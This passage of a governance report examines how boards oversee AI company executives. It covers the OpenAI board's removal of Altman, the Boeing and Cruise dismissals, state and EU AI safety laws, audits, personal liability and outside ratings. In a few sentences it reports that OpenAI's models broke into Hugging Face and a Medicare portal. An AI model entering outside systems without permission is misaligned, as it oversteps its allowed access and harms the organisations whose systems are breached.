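Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it overcame the directors by offering a job to every OpenAI employee. More than 700 of about 770 staff signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). The directors still had the legal right to keep Altman out, but doing so might have left the company with almost no staff.

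Only D'Angelo kept his board seat. Bret Taylor, whom the staff's letter had proposed as a director, became chair. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalls a call that weekend in which the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. He also recalls executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit's director can defend that view in principle, but it gave staff little reason to stay.

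### What the directors had learned

Most of the detail about Altman's alleged lack of candour came out later, much of it in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

- Toner learned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.
- Altman allegedly misled directors about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies.
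- Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by the internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.
- The use of GPT-4 in India was another red flag for the directors, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Microsoft had reportedly tried out the model there before the internal safety board approved it.
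- Altman allegedly misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. Toner had recently published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety.

Altman disputes this account. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

The directors did little to test the allegations before acting. Their main document was a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote at the outside directors' request, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever accepted Murati's account of what Altman had said about the safety review without asking Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented. The memo named other witnesses, but as far as Sutskever knew, no director had spoken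 to them. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. That fear was reasonable if the memo was right. But secrecy kept the board from checking the memo's evidence or preparing Microsoft and the staff for Altman's dismissal. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

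The board also misjudged Mira Murati, its choice to succeed Altman. She had supplied much of the evidence, but Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that she was the first to sign the staff's letter. According to Toner, Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could make its decision look legitimate. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that the outcome depended largely on her own support. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back.

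### Safety, candour or trust

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the report. In a summary it released in March 2024, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its powers but had not conducted a full inquiry or let Altman respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

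The claim that the directors dismissed Altman for releasing something dangerous is therefore weak. Murati also described her concerns as entirely about management. But several of the false statements he allegedly made were about safety reviews, and a board cannot oversee safety if the chief executive misinforms it about those reviews.

The evidence that Altman lacked candour is stronger. Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever all testified to it, although Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, so they are not four independent witnesses. WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement accurately described its reasons. This supports the directors' sincerity, but the summary of the review does not settle whether Altman had lied. Toner and McCauley clearly thought he had. Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024) reported that they wrote after the review that "deception,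 manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

Almost everyone agrees that trust between OpenAI's board and Sam Altman had broken down. That was legally enough for the board to dismiss him, but it could not persuade employees who still trusted him. Lost trust is also a poor basis for milder sanctions, because an executive can't restore it by a deadline.

Written rules would have given the directors a better case. After ChatGPT's release, the board could have required the chief executive to tell directors about every major launch a week in advance. If he broke that rule, it could have recorded a warning, and if he broke it again, it could have taken over approval of releases. By November 2023 the board might have had a list of broken rules to show the staff. But these steps would have needed a majority, and an earlier board might have refused to issue even a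 warning. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and testified that he had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

### Dennis Muilenburg at Boeing

Boeing's directors had highly visible grounds for dismissing their chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, but he stayed in the job for more than nine months after the second 737 MAX crash. In October 2019 they gave his role as chair to David Calhoun, and later that month Boeing replaced the head of its commercial aircraft division. Muilenburg kept predicting that the aircraft would soon fly again. In December the American aviation regulator rebuked Boeing for an unrealistic timetable, and the company announced that it would stop producing the aircraft. A week later, on 23 December, Boeing announced that Muilenburg had resigned and Calhoun would succeed him. The board said the company needed new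 leadership to restore confidence and repair relations with regulators and customers.

Muilenburg received no severance pay or bonus for 2019, and he forfeited share awards worth about $14.6 million. But he still left with $62 million in shares and pension benefits. Other executives could reasonably conclude that they would leave rich even after a catastrophe.

Boeing's change of chief executive lasted, but it did not fix the company's manufacturing problems. Calhoun, the new chief executive, had been a director since 2009 and shared responsibility for the board's earlier failures. In March 2024, less than three months after a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, he announced that he would leave too.

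### Kyle Vogt at Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, lost its chief executive much faster. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day and tried to play them the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings. The staff did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive and a co-founder, resigned on 19 November. In December Cruise dismissed nine other senior people, including its chief legal officer and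 the heads of operations and government affairs.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which GM and Cruise had hired, blamed poor leadership, mistaken judgements and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive anyone. Cruise published the report in January 2024, so outsiders could judge the reasons. In November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report with federal regulators about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

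### What makes a dismissal hold

Boeing and Cruise both announced resignations, though both chief executives left under heavy pressure. Neither company had to take its chief executive back.

| | OpenAI | Boeing | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public could see | No accident and no examples of misconduct | Two crashes and a grounded fleet | A crash and suspended permits |
| Successor | Murati, who then backed Altman | Calhoun, already the chair | Two executives whom GM supported |
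| Who chose the directors | The directors themselves | Many shareholders, none with control | Mainly GM, which owned about 80% |
| What staff could do | Follow Altman to Microsoft | Stay, or look for work separately | Stay, or look for work separately |

OpenAI's case shows that a board needs more than protection from shareholders' votes to dismiss a chief executive. No shareholder could remove OpenAI's directors, though a founder with most of the votes could have replaced them. They still lost, because the employees and the company that supplied the computing could carry on without them. Before dismissing a chief executive, a board should find out whether the largest investors and suppliers would keep supporting the company under a successor. It can ask this every year as part of ordinary succession planning, without revealing any plan to dismiss anyone.

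The same planning should identify a successor who could start within a day and has agreed to defend the decision publicly. Directors should ask the successor directly whether they will defend it, particularly if the successor is also a witness. If nobody inside the company will agree, a director with relevant experience can take over temporarily, as long as that director was not partly responsible for the failure.

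A public explanation should say which rule the executive broke, what they did and when the board learned of it. Directors can usually state facts that documents prove, although lawyers often advise them to give no details because the executive might sue for defamation. OpenAI's board issued a second statement on 19 November about Altman's "lack of transparency", again without an example, and most of the staff sided with him the next day.

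Money made the staff's decision easier, because OpenAI employees were expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It is hard to know how much this mattered, because many employees also liked Altman, believed in their work or resented an unexplained decision. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal and then signed the staff's letter, estimated at the trial that his stake was worth about $7 billion. He testified that he was not worried about his own shares. He said he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

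A board can reduce this pressure by not dismissing anyone just before a share sale, or by getting buyers to commit to the sale whoever is in charge. Staff at a listed company have less to lose from a dismissal. If the share price falls by 10%, an employee with $5 million of listed shares loses $500,000, whereas an employee of an unlisted company might lose the only chance for years to sell any shares. Anthropic's listing may therefore have made it somewhat easier for its board to dismiss an executive.

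### Whether boards act too late

The Boeing and Cruise cases support the common complaint that boards act only after harm becomes expensive. By the time Muilenburg left, 346 people had died and the grounding had cost Boeing more than $9 billion. Vogt left within seven weeks of the crash, but only after Cruise had lost its permits and stopped driverless operations nationwide.

Directors are slow to dismiss chief executives even for poor financial results. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the economist Lucian Taylor found that large American companies dismissed about 2% of their chief executives a year. He estimated that boards behaved as if replacing a chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million, and that most of this figure reflected the chief executive's hold over the board rather than a real cost to shareholders. Directors have even less evidence to act on when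 the concern is safety, because years of good results can follow a dangerous decision.

The problem is probably smaller than the public record suggests, because a board that quietly removes a careless executive before an accident may announce only that the person left for family reasons. But OpenAI's experience suggests that early dismissals are harder to defend. Its directors acted before any disaster, so they could not point to victims, a grounded fleet or a suspended permit.

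Milder sanctions help because directors can use them early and often. Suppose dismissal would cost an executive $40 million, but the board dismisses someone after only one safety breach in 50. The expected penalty for a breach is then $0.8 million. If the board instead cut the executive's bonus by $1.5 million after four breaches in five, the expected penalty would be $1.2 million, so the smaller sanction would deter more. Bonus cuts also give the board a record to rely on if it later has to dismiss the executive.

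### Whether easy sanctions lead to concealment

A board that punishes executives readily may hear about fewer problems. The best-known evidence is a 1996 study of eight hospital nursing units, in which Amy Edmondson found that units with more supportive managers recorded higher rates of medication errors. She concluded that nurses in those units were probably more willing to report mistakes, not more likely to make them. The sample was small, but executives have more to lose than nurses do, which should make them even more inclined to hide mistakes.

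Staff also notice who gets punished. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety group. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the policy specialist Charlie Bullock says California law protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private outsiders. OpenAI may therefore have been within its rights, but much depends on what the researchers shared, which is not public. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says he had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers warned that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026).

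Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility for its agents' hacks. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a penalty for any executive over the hacks. It may have imposed one privately, but employees who see only the researchers' dismissal could conclude that they are more likely to be punished for talking about a safety problem than for causing one.

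The board can reduce concealment without giving up sanctions. Executives rarely discover a serious problem alone, as the 100 Cruise employees show, so hiding one requires many people to stay silent. If the board protects those who speak up, hiding a problem becomes much riskier. The board can also promise that an executive who reports an honest mistake within 24 hours will face nothing worse than a recorded warning and a repair plan. It could still suspend the executive's authority over releases while it investigates, as long as it restores that authority if the account proves true. The promise should not cover deliberate breaches or a third report of the same failure, or executives could keep breaking a rule by confessing promptly each time.

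## Making the board itself answer to outsiders

A board can adopt good safety rules and never enforce them. Shareholders can sue directors who breach their duties in bad faith, but they rarely win, and people outside the company can't bring these suits. If directors do nothing, outsiders still have some power to get information, impose penalties or force changes.

| Outsider | What they can compel | Main limit |
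|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Documents, and fines for breaking an AI safety law | The fines are small |
| European Commission | Information, access to a model for testing, new safeguards, withdrawal from the European market, and fines | Its orders cover only the European market |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and sworn testimony | It usually can't fine a company for a first offence |
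| Shareholders | A vote | Directors can ignore most proposals, even successful ones |
| Independent raters | Nothing | They depend on what companies publish |

### What the AI laws require

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models. The state laws place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They cover catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

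| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Computing operations used in training | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25, in general |
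| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No, but the code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
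| Duty on directors or named executives | None, but directors must see staff's safety disclosures | None | None, but directors must see staff's safety disclosures | The code asks companies to assign roles to a board committee and executives |

None of the state laws makes a director or executive personally liable for safety. The closest provision is a rule in California and Illinois about anonymous reports from staff. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, so directors who receive a report can't later claim ignorance. Officers and directors accused in a report don't receive it.

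However, the rule covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a fault while doing other work may have to rely on general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed the group.

All three states also require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. This makes a company's promises legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high hacking risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".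 A regulator would struggle to win a case based on such wording.

### The hacks that SB 53 missed

California's AI safety law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company without injuring anyone can fall outside all four. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

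New York and Illinois copied the definition almost word for word, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. If the state laws had covered the Medicare portal breach, which OpenAI had recorded by 12 August 2026, a 15-day deadline would have required a report to state officials by 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline by 15 August. Both dates are at least two weeks before OpenAI contacted the Australian government. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and under it a company should send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

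*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report accepts the law's basic method, in which companies design their own safeguards and officials check them, because companies have most of the technical knowledge. This method is reasonable for a new technology, but it depends on officials hearing about what they need to check.

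New York could close the gap without passing another law. According to the New York State Senate's text, the RAISE Act sets up an office in the state's financial regulator that can consider further reporting requirements. The office could, for example, require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission.

### Small fines and large ones

The state fines are too small to change a decision about a major release. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. New York's original bill would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but legislators cut them to match California's more closely, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the higher fines would have been small beside the $2 billion launch. The state laws are therefore more likely to work through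 publicity, or by letting shareholders accuse directors of ignoring the law.

European fines are large enough to matter by themselves. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a whole year, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, enough to wipe out the profit from that launch.

The state laws may not last, either, because Congress could override all three. Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

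### Audits in Illinois

California dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Illinois requires an independent audit every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Auditors and developers may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

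The audit must cover internal controls, including the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its safety commitments. An auditor could therefore report that a head of safety has no authority to stop anything. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The auditor still checks only whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. American law addressed this conflict of interest in financial audits by requiring a listed company's audit committee, rather than its chief executive, to hire and oversee the auditor. A board can do the same for safety by having its safety committee choose the auditor.

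### The European code's division of responsibility

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most specific about who at a company should do what. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a straightforward way to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

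The code divides responsibility for severe risks into four roles.

| Role | Work | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks from particular models | Heads of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Help and challenge the people who own the risks | A senior executive with no responsibility for research or products |
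| Assurance | Check that the system works, and tell the board | The head of internal audit |

It also calls for companies to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. A European official would have good reason to start by asking about OpenAI's safety committee, because OpenAI's nonprofit had no visible staff to help the committee.

But the company pays the fines, not whoever held the role. A board could comply by naming four people, even if it never asked them anything.

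### Making bankers personally responsible

Britain went further with its banks. The parliamentary commission that criticised their three lines of defence also found that senior bankers had escaped punishment after 2008 by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since March 2016, under what is now the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators have had to approve each senior manager in advance. The bank gives regulators a signed statement of that person's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime also covers some non-executive directors, including the chairs of the board and of its risk, audit and pay committees.

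The case most like a bad AI release is that of TSB, a bank that moved about five million customers to a new computer system in April 2018. Many could not use their accounts for days or weeks. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had relied on the main supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. A regulator fined him £81,620 in 2023. TSB paid £48.65 million in fines.

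British rules barred the bank from paying Abarca's fine for him, whereas Boeing's directors paid nothing towards a $237.5 million settlement. But Abarca's fine came five years after the failure, and regulators have punished very few people for poor oversight under the regime. Recklessly causing a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence that carries up to seven years in prison, but nobody appears to have been prosecuted for it.

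In the Bank of England's 2020 evaluation of the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved individuals' behaviour. That is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and British banks had not faced a crisis like 2008 that would test the regime. The regime's more certain achievement is that a bank now knows who is in charge of each risk. The executives in IBM's survey, by contrast, disagreed about who should answer for harm done by an AI agent.

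A board could quickly copy this part of the regime by listing the company's main hazards, naming one executive as responsible for each, having those executives sign the list, and publishing it.

### Certified accounts and online safety

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they know of no material falsehood in it, that they have evaluated the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any serious weakness. Executives who knowingly certify a false report face up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if they do so wilfully.

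Prosecutors also find it hard to prove what executives knew in these cases. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the act. All five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over a fraud of about $2.7 billion, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005.

The act coincided with a change in executives' behaviour. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that, after it passed, companies relied less on accounting judgements to flatter their profits and more on real decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Xue Wang found in 2010 that finance chiefs at companies with weak controls earned less after the act and were more likely to lose their jobs. Neither study can separate the effect of certification from that of the act's other rules or the shock of the scandals. Wang's result is still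 encouraging, because it suggests that boards act on weak controls when the weaknesses have to be published.

Certification suits statements that an auditor can test. An AI executive who certified that a model was "safe" would be giving an opinion that a prosecutor could hardly prove false. The executive could instead certify that staff had finished every required test, that the board had seen every result, and that no safeguard was switched off.

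Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 exposes managers of social media and search companies to criminal prosecution, but only in narrow circumstances. Ofcom, the regulator, can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a request for information. That manager can face up to two years in prison if the company commits an offence, such as giving false information, and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it. A company also commits a crime if it disobeys certain Ofcom orders about children's safety, and directors or managers who agreed to the offence or caused it by neglect can be guilty too.

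An honest executive can easily stay within these rules, because an offence usually requires the company to have defied a specific request or order. But the rules don't address harm that occurs before Ofcom intervenes. Ofcom's early penalties were for companies, such as the £20,000 fine it gave the message board 4chan in October 2025, so there is little evidence about how the threat of prison affects managers.

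### Whether personal liability drives good people away

Executives and investors often object that able people will refuse jobs that could ruin them. Britain has already weakened its banking rules because of this worry. The original plan would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but before the rules took effect, the government changed them so that regulators had to prove that managers had not. In July 2025 it proposed to halve the rules' administrative burden, partly because slow approvals made it harder to hire people from abroad.

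The best evidence on how liability affects boards comes from American companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang found in 2009 that directors' pay and the cost of insuring them rose sharply after the act, especially relative to sales at small companies. Companies still found enough directors, and boards grew. But new directors were more likely to be lawyers, financial experts or retired executives, and less likely to be running another company.

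A frontier AI company can easily afford the higher pay, but the change in who applies is a more serious concern. Few people understand advanced AI well enough to oversee it, and a specialist with other offers may not accept the risk of prosecution. A rule that punished directors for any disaster would deter more of these specialists, since even a careful director can be unlucky. Liability for lying, hiding a test result or disobeying an order would mostly deter people the company should not want.

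### Investigators who can demand evidence

Delaware now makes it hard for shareholders to see directors' emails, but government investigators don't need to meet the same test. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

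These demands are useful because executives must answer questions under oath, one at a time, about what they knew and what they told directors, but they are not findings of wrongdoing. The FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive practices, so it fits best where a company has told customers one thing about safety while its own staff believed another, and less well where a model harms people who never dealt with the company.

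The FTC can also change a board through a settlement. Its 2019 agreement with Facebook, which included a $5 billion penalty, required an independent privacy committee whose members Mark Zuckerberg could not remove alone. Zuckerberg also had to certify every quarter that the company was running the required privacy programme, and faced civil and criminal penalties if he certified this falsely. In 2023 the FTC imposed duties on an executive personally. After a data breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly, it ordered the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at any future company where he held a similar position, if it collected data on more than 25,000 people.

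An FTC settlement with an AI company could require both a safety committee that the chief executive can't dismiss and a signed certificate that the company has followed its safety framework. The FTC would first need a strong case, and its priorities change with each administration.

State attorneys general are also investigating, mostly under older laws. The California Department of Justice served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September in an inquiry that includes the Hugging Face attack (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). That inquiry could still uncover what directors knew, even though SB 53 did not require a report. In a joint letter, several states argued that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From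 OpenAI*). California and Delaware can also enforce their agreements with OpenAI.

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, alleging that they knowingly released and aggressively marketed ChatGPT while hiding serious risks (Fortune, 2026). In a statement from his office, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier accused them of ignoring internal and external safety warnings. No court has yet tested these claims. If the case continues, Florida's lawyers could obtain any such warnings and find out whether the board saw them. As a named defendant, Altman must also answer the claims himself, although companies often pay their executives' legal costs.

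### What shareholders have voted for

Investors in a listed company can propose resolutions for the annual meeting, but most resolutions only ask the directors to act. The 2024 votes at Meta and Alphabet show how little chance they have of passing where founders control the votes. Apple is a useful comparison because it has no controlling shareholder.

| Company | What the 2024 proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
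|---|---|---|
| Meta | Targets and yearly figures on harm to children | About 18% |
| Meta | A report on misinformation from generative AI | Roughly 17% |
| Alphabet | A report on misinformation from generative AI | Roughly 17% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight written into a board committee's charter | Under 10% |
| Apple | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 37% |

All five failed, but the totals at Meta understate the support among outside investors. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes, about 60% of the total, against the child safety proposal, the 18% in favour made up about 45% of the remaining votes. Directors who see only the official result may miss this discontent.

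Alphabet's outside investors were much less keen to change the committee's charter. Even if the founders cast just over half of all votes, all against the proposal, no more than about a fifth of the remaining votes supported it. Investors seem more willing to ask for a report than to tell a board how to organise itself. Many large funds also own shares across the whole market and rarely want a public dispute with one company.

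Shareholder proposals are also getting harder to put to a vote. In November 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, stopped giving their view on most requests from companies to exclude proposals. Companies can now exclude them more easily, but they risk a lawsuit.

Shareholders can have more influence by publishing vote totals that exclude the founder's shares, and by voting against the chair of the committee responsible for safety. At a controlled company, a director who loses most of the independent vote keeps the seat but has to explain the result to colleagues and journalists. Even this pressure is weak at OpenAI, which is unlisted, and at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote public investors on general matters.

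### Outside ratings

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The study's score for risk governance covers board-level oversight, decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The median governance score was 20%. Most companies described no executive dedicated to managing risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal audit. It was often unclear who could make the final decision or veto it. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so boards could improve a great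 deal with existing methods.

The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers more than frameworks, including whistleblower policies and safety research. Its December 2025 edition graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received C+, Google DeepMind C, and the other five some form of D. No company did better than D on its plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

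Ratings can embarrass a board, and they let outsiders compare companies that describe themselves in similar language. But a high score for a written policy does not show that the company follows it, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was. Anthropic had the best score in their study and still missed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters. OpenAI shared the top grade in the AI Safety Index seven months before it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

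Policies also change after raters score them. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, so its 34% score is for a version that no longer applies. And once companies know the criteria, they can add wording that meets them without changing what staff do.

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found in 2015 that the values large American companies advertised on their websites had no relation to the companies' financial performance. Companies did perform better when employees regarded top managers as honest and ethical. The study did not measure safety, but it also suggests that a rater would learn more from an anonymous staff survey than from rereading the framework.

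### Judging a board from public evidence

Outsiders should give the most weight to evidence that a careless board would be reluctant to produce. Suppose 90% of boards that oversee safety well publish a detailed committee charter, and 70% of other boards do too. Reading a board's charter would then raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that it oversees safety well from 50% to only 56%. Now suppose 40% of the good boards have publicly held back a finished product over safety, compared with 5% of the others. Learning of such a decision would raise the estimate from 50% to 89%. These percentages are invented, but publishing a charter does demand much less of a board than holding back a product.

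Boards have good reasons to keep some security matters secret, so a missing document does not prove neglect. They have less reason to hide who made a decision, when directors learned of an incident, or how much a bonus depended on safety.

| Evidence | Where to find it | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to delay or refuse a release | Company announcements, court testimony | The company names the fault and who decided | Every release arrives on the planned date |
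| Dates of serious incidents | Company disclosures, government documents | Days between the event, its discovery and a call to directors and victims | Months of delay, or an outsider finds it first |
| Consequences for executives | Pay statements, announcements | An executive lost pay or authority after a serious breach | Only safety staff have left |
| Safety in the bonus plan | The yearly statement to shareholders | A published weight, target, result and payment | Directors merely "considered" safety |
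| Outside audits | Published reports, from 2028 in Illinois | The safety committee chose the auditor, and the company repaired faults by a stated date | A favourable summary with the reasons removed |
| Changes to the safety framework | Earlier versions on the company's website or in web archives | A change made before testing, with reasons | A weaker rule soon after a model failed the old one |
| The safety committee's powers | Its charter | It can stop a release, and its remit includes harm to outsiders | It "assists the board" with risk in general |
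| The committee's members | The yearly statement to shareholders | Experts in AI and in hazardous industries, without ties to executives | Seats left empty for months, or directors who sell to the company |
| Treatment of people who raise concerns | Court cases, interviews, staff surveys | An independent inquiry before any dismissal | Several safety staff leave or lose their jobs after a dispute |
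| Dealings with regulators | Government announcements, court records | Full answers without a court order | False or incomplete statements |
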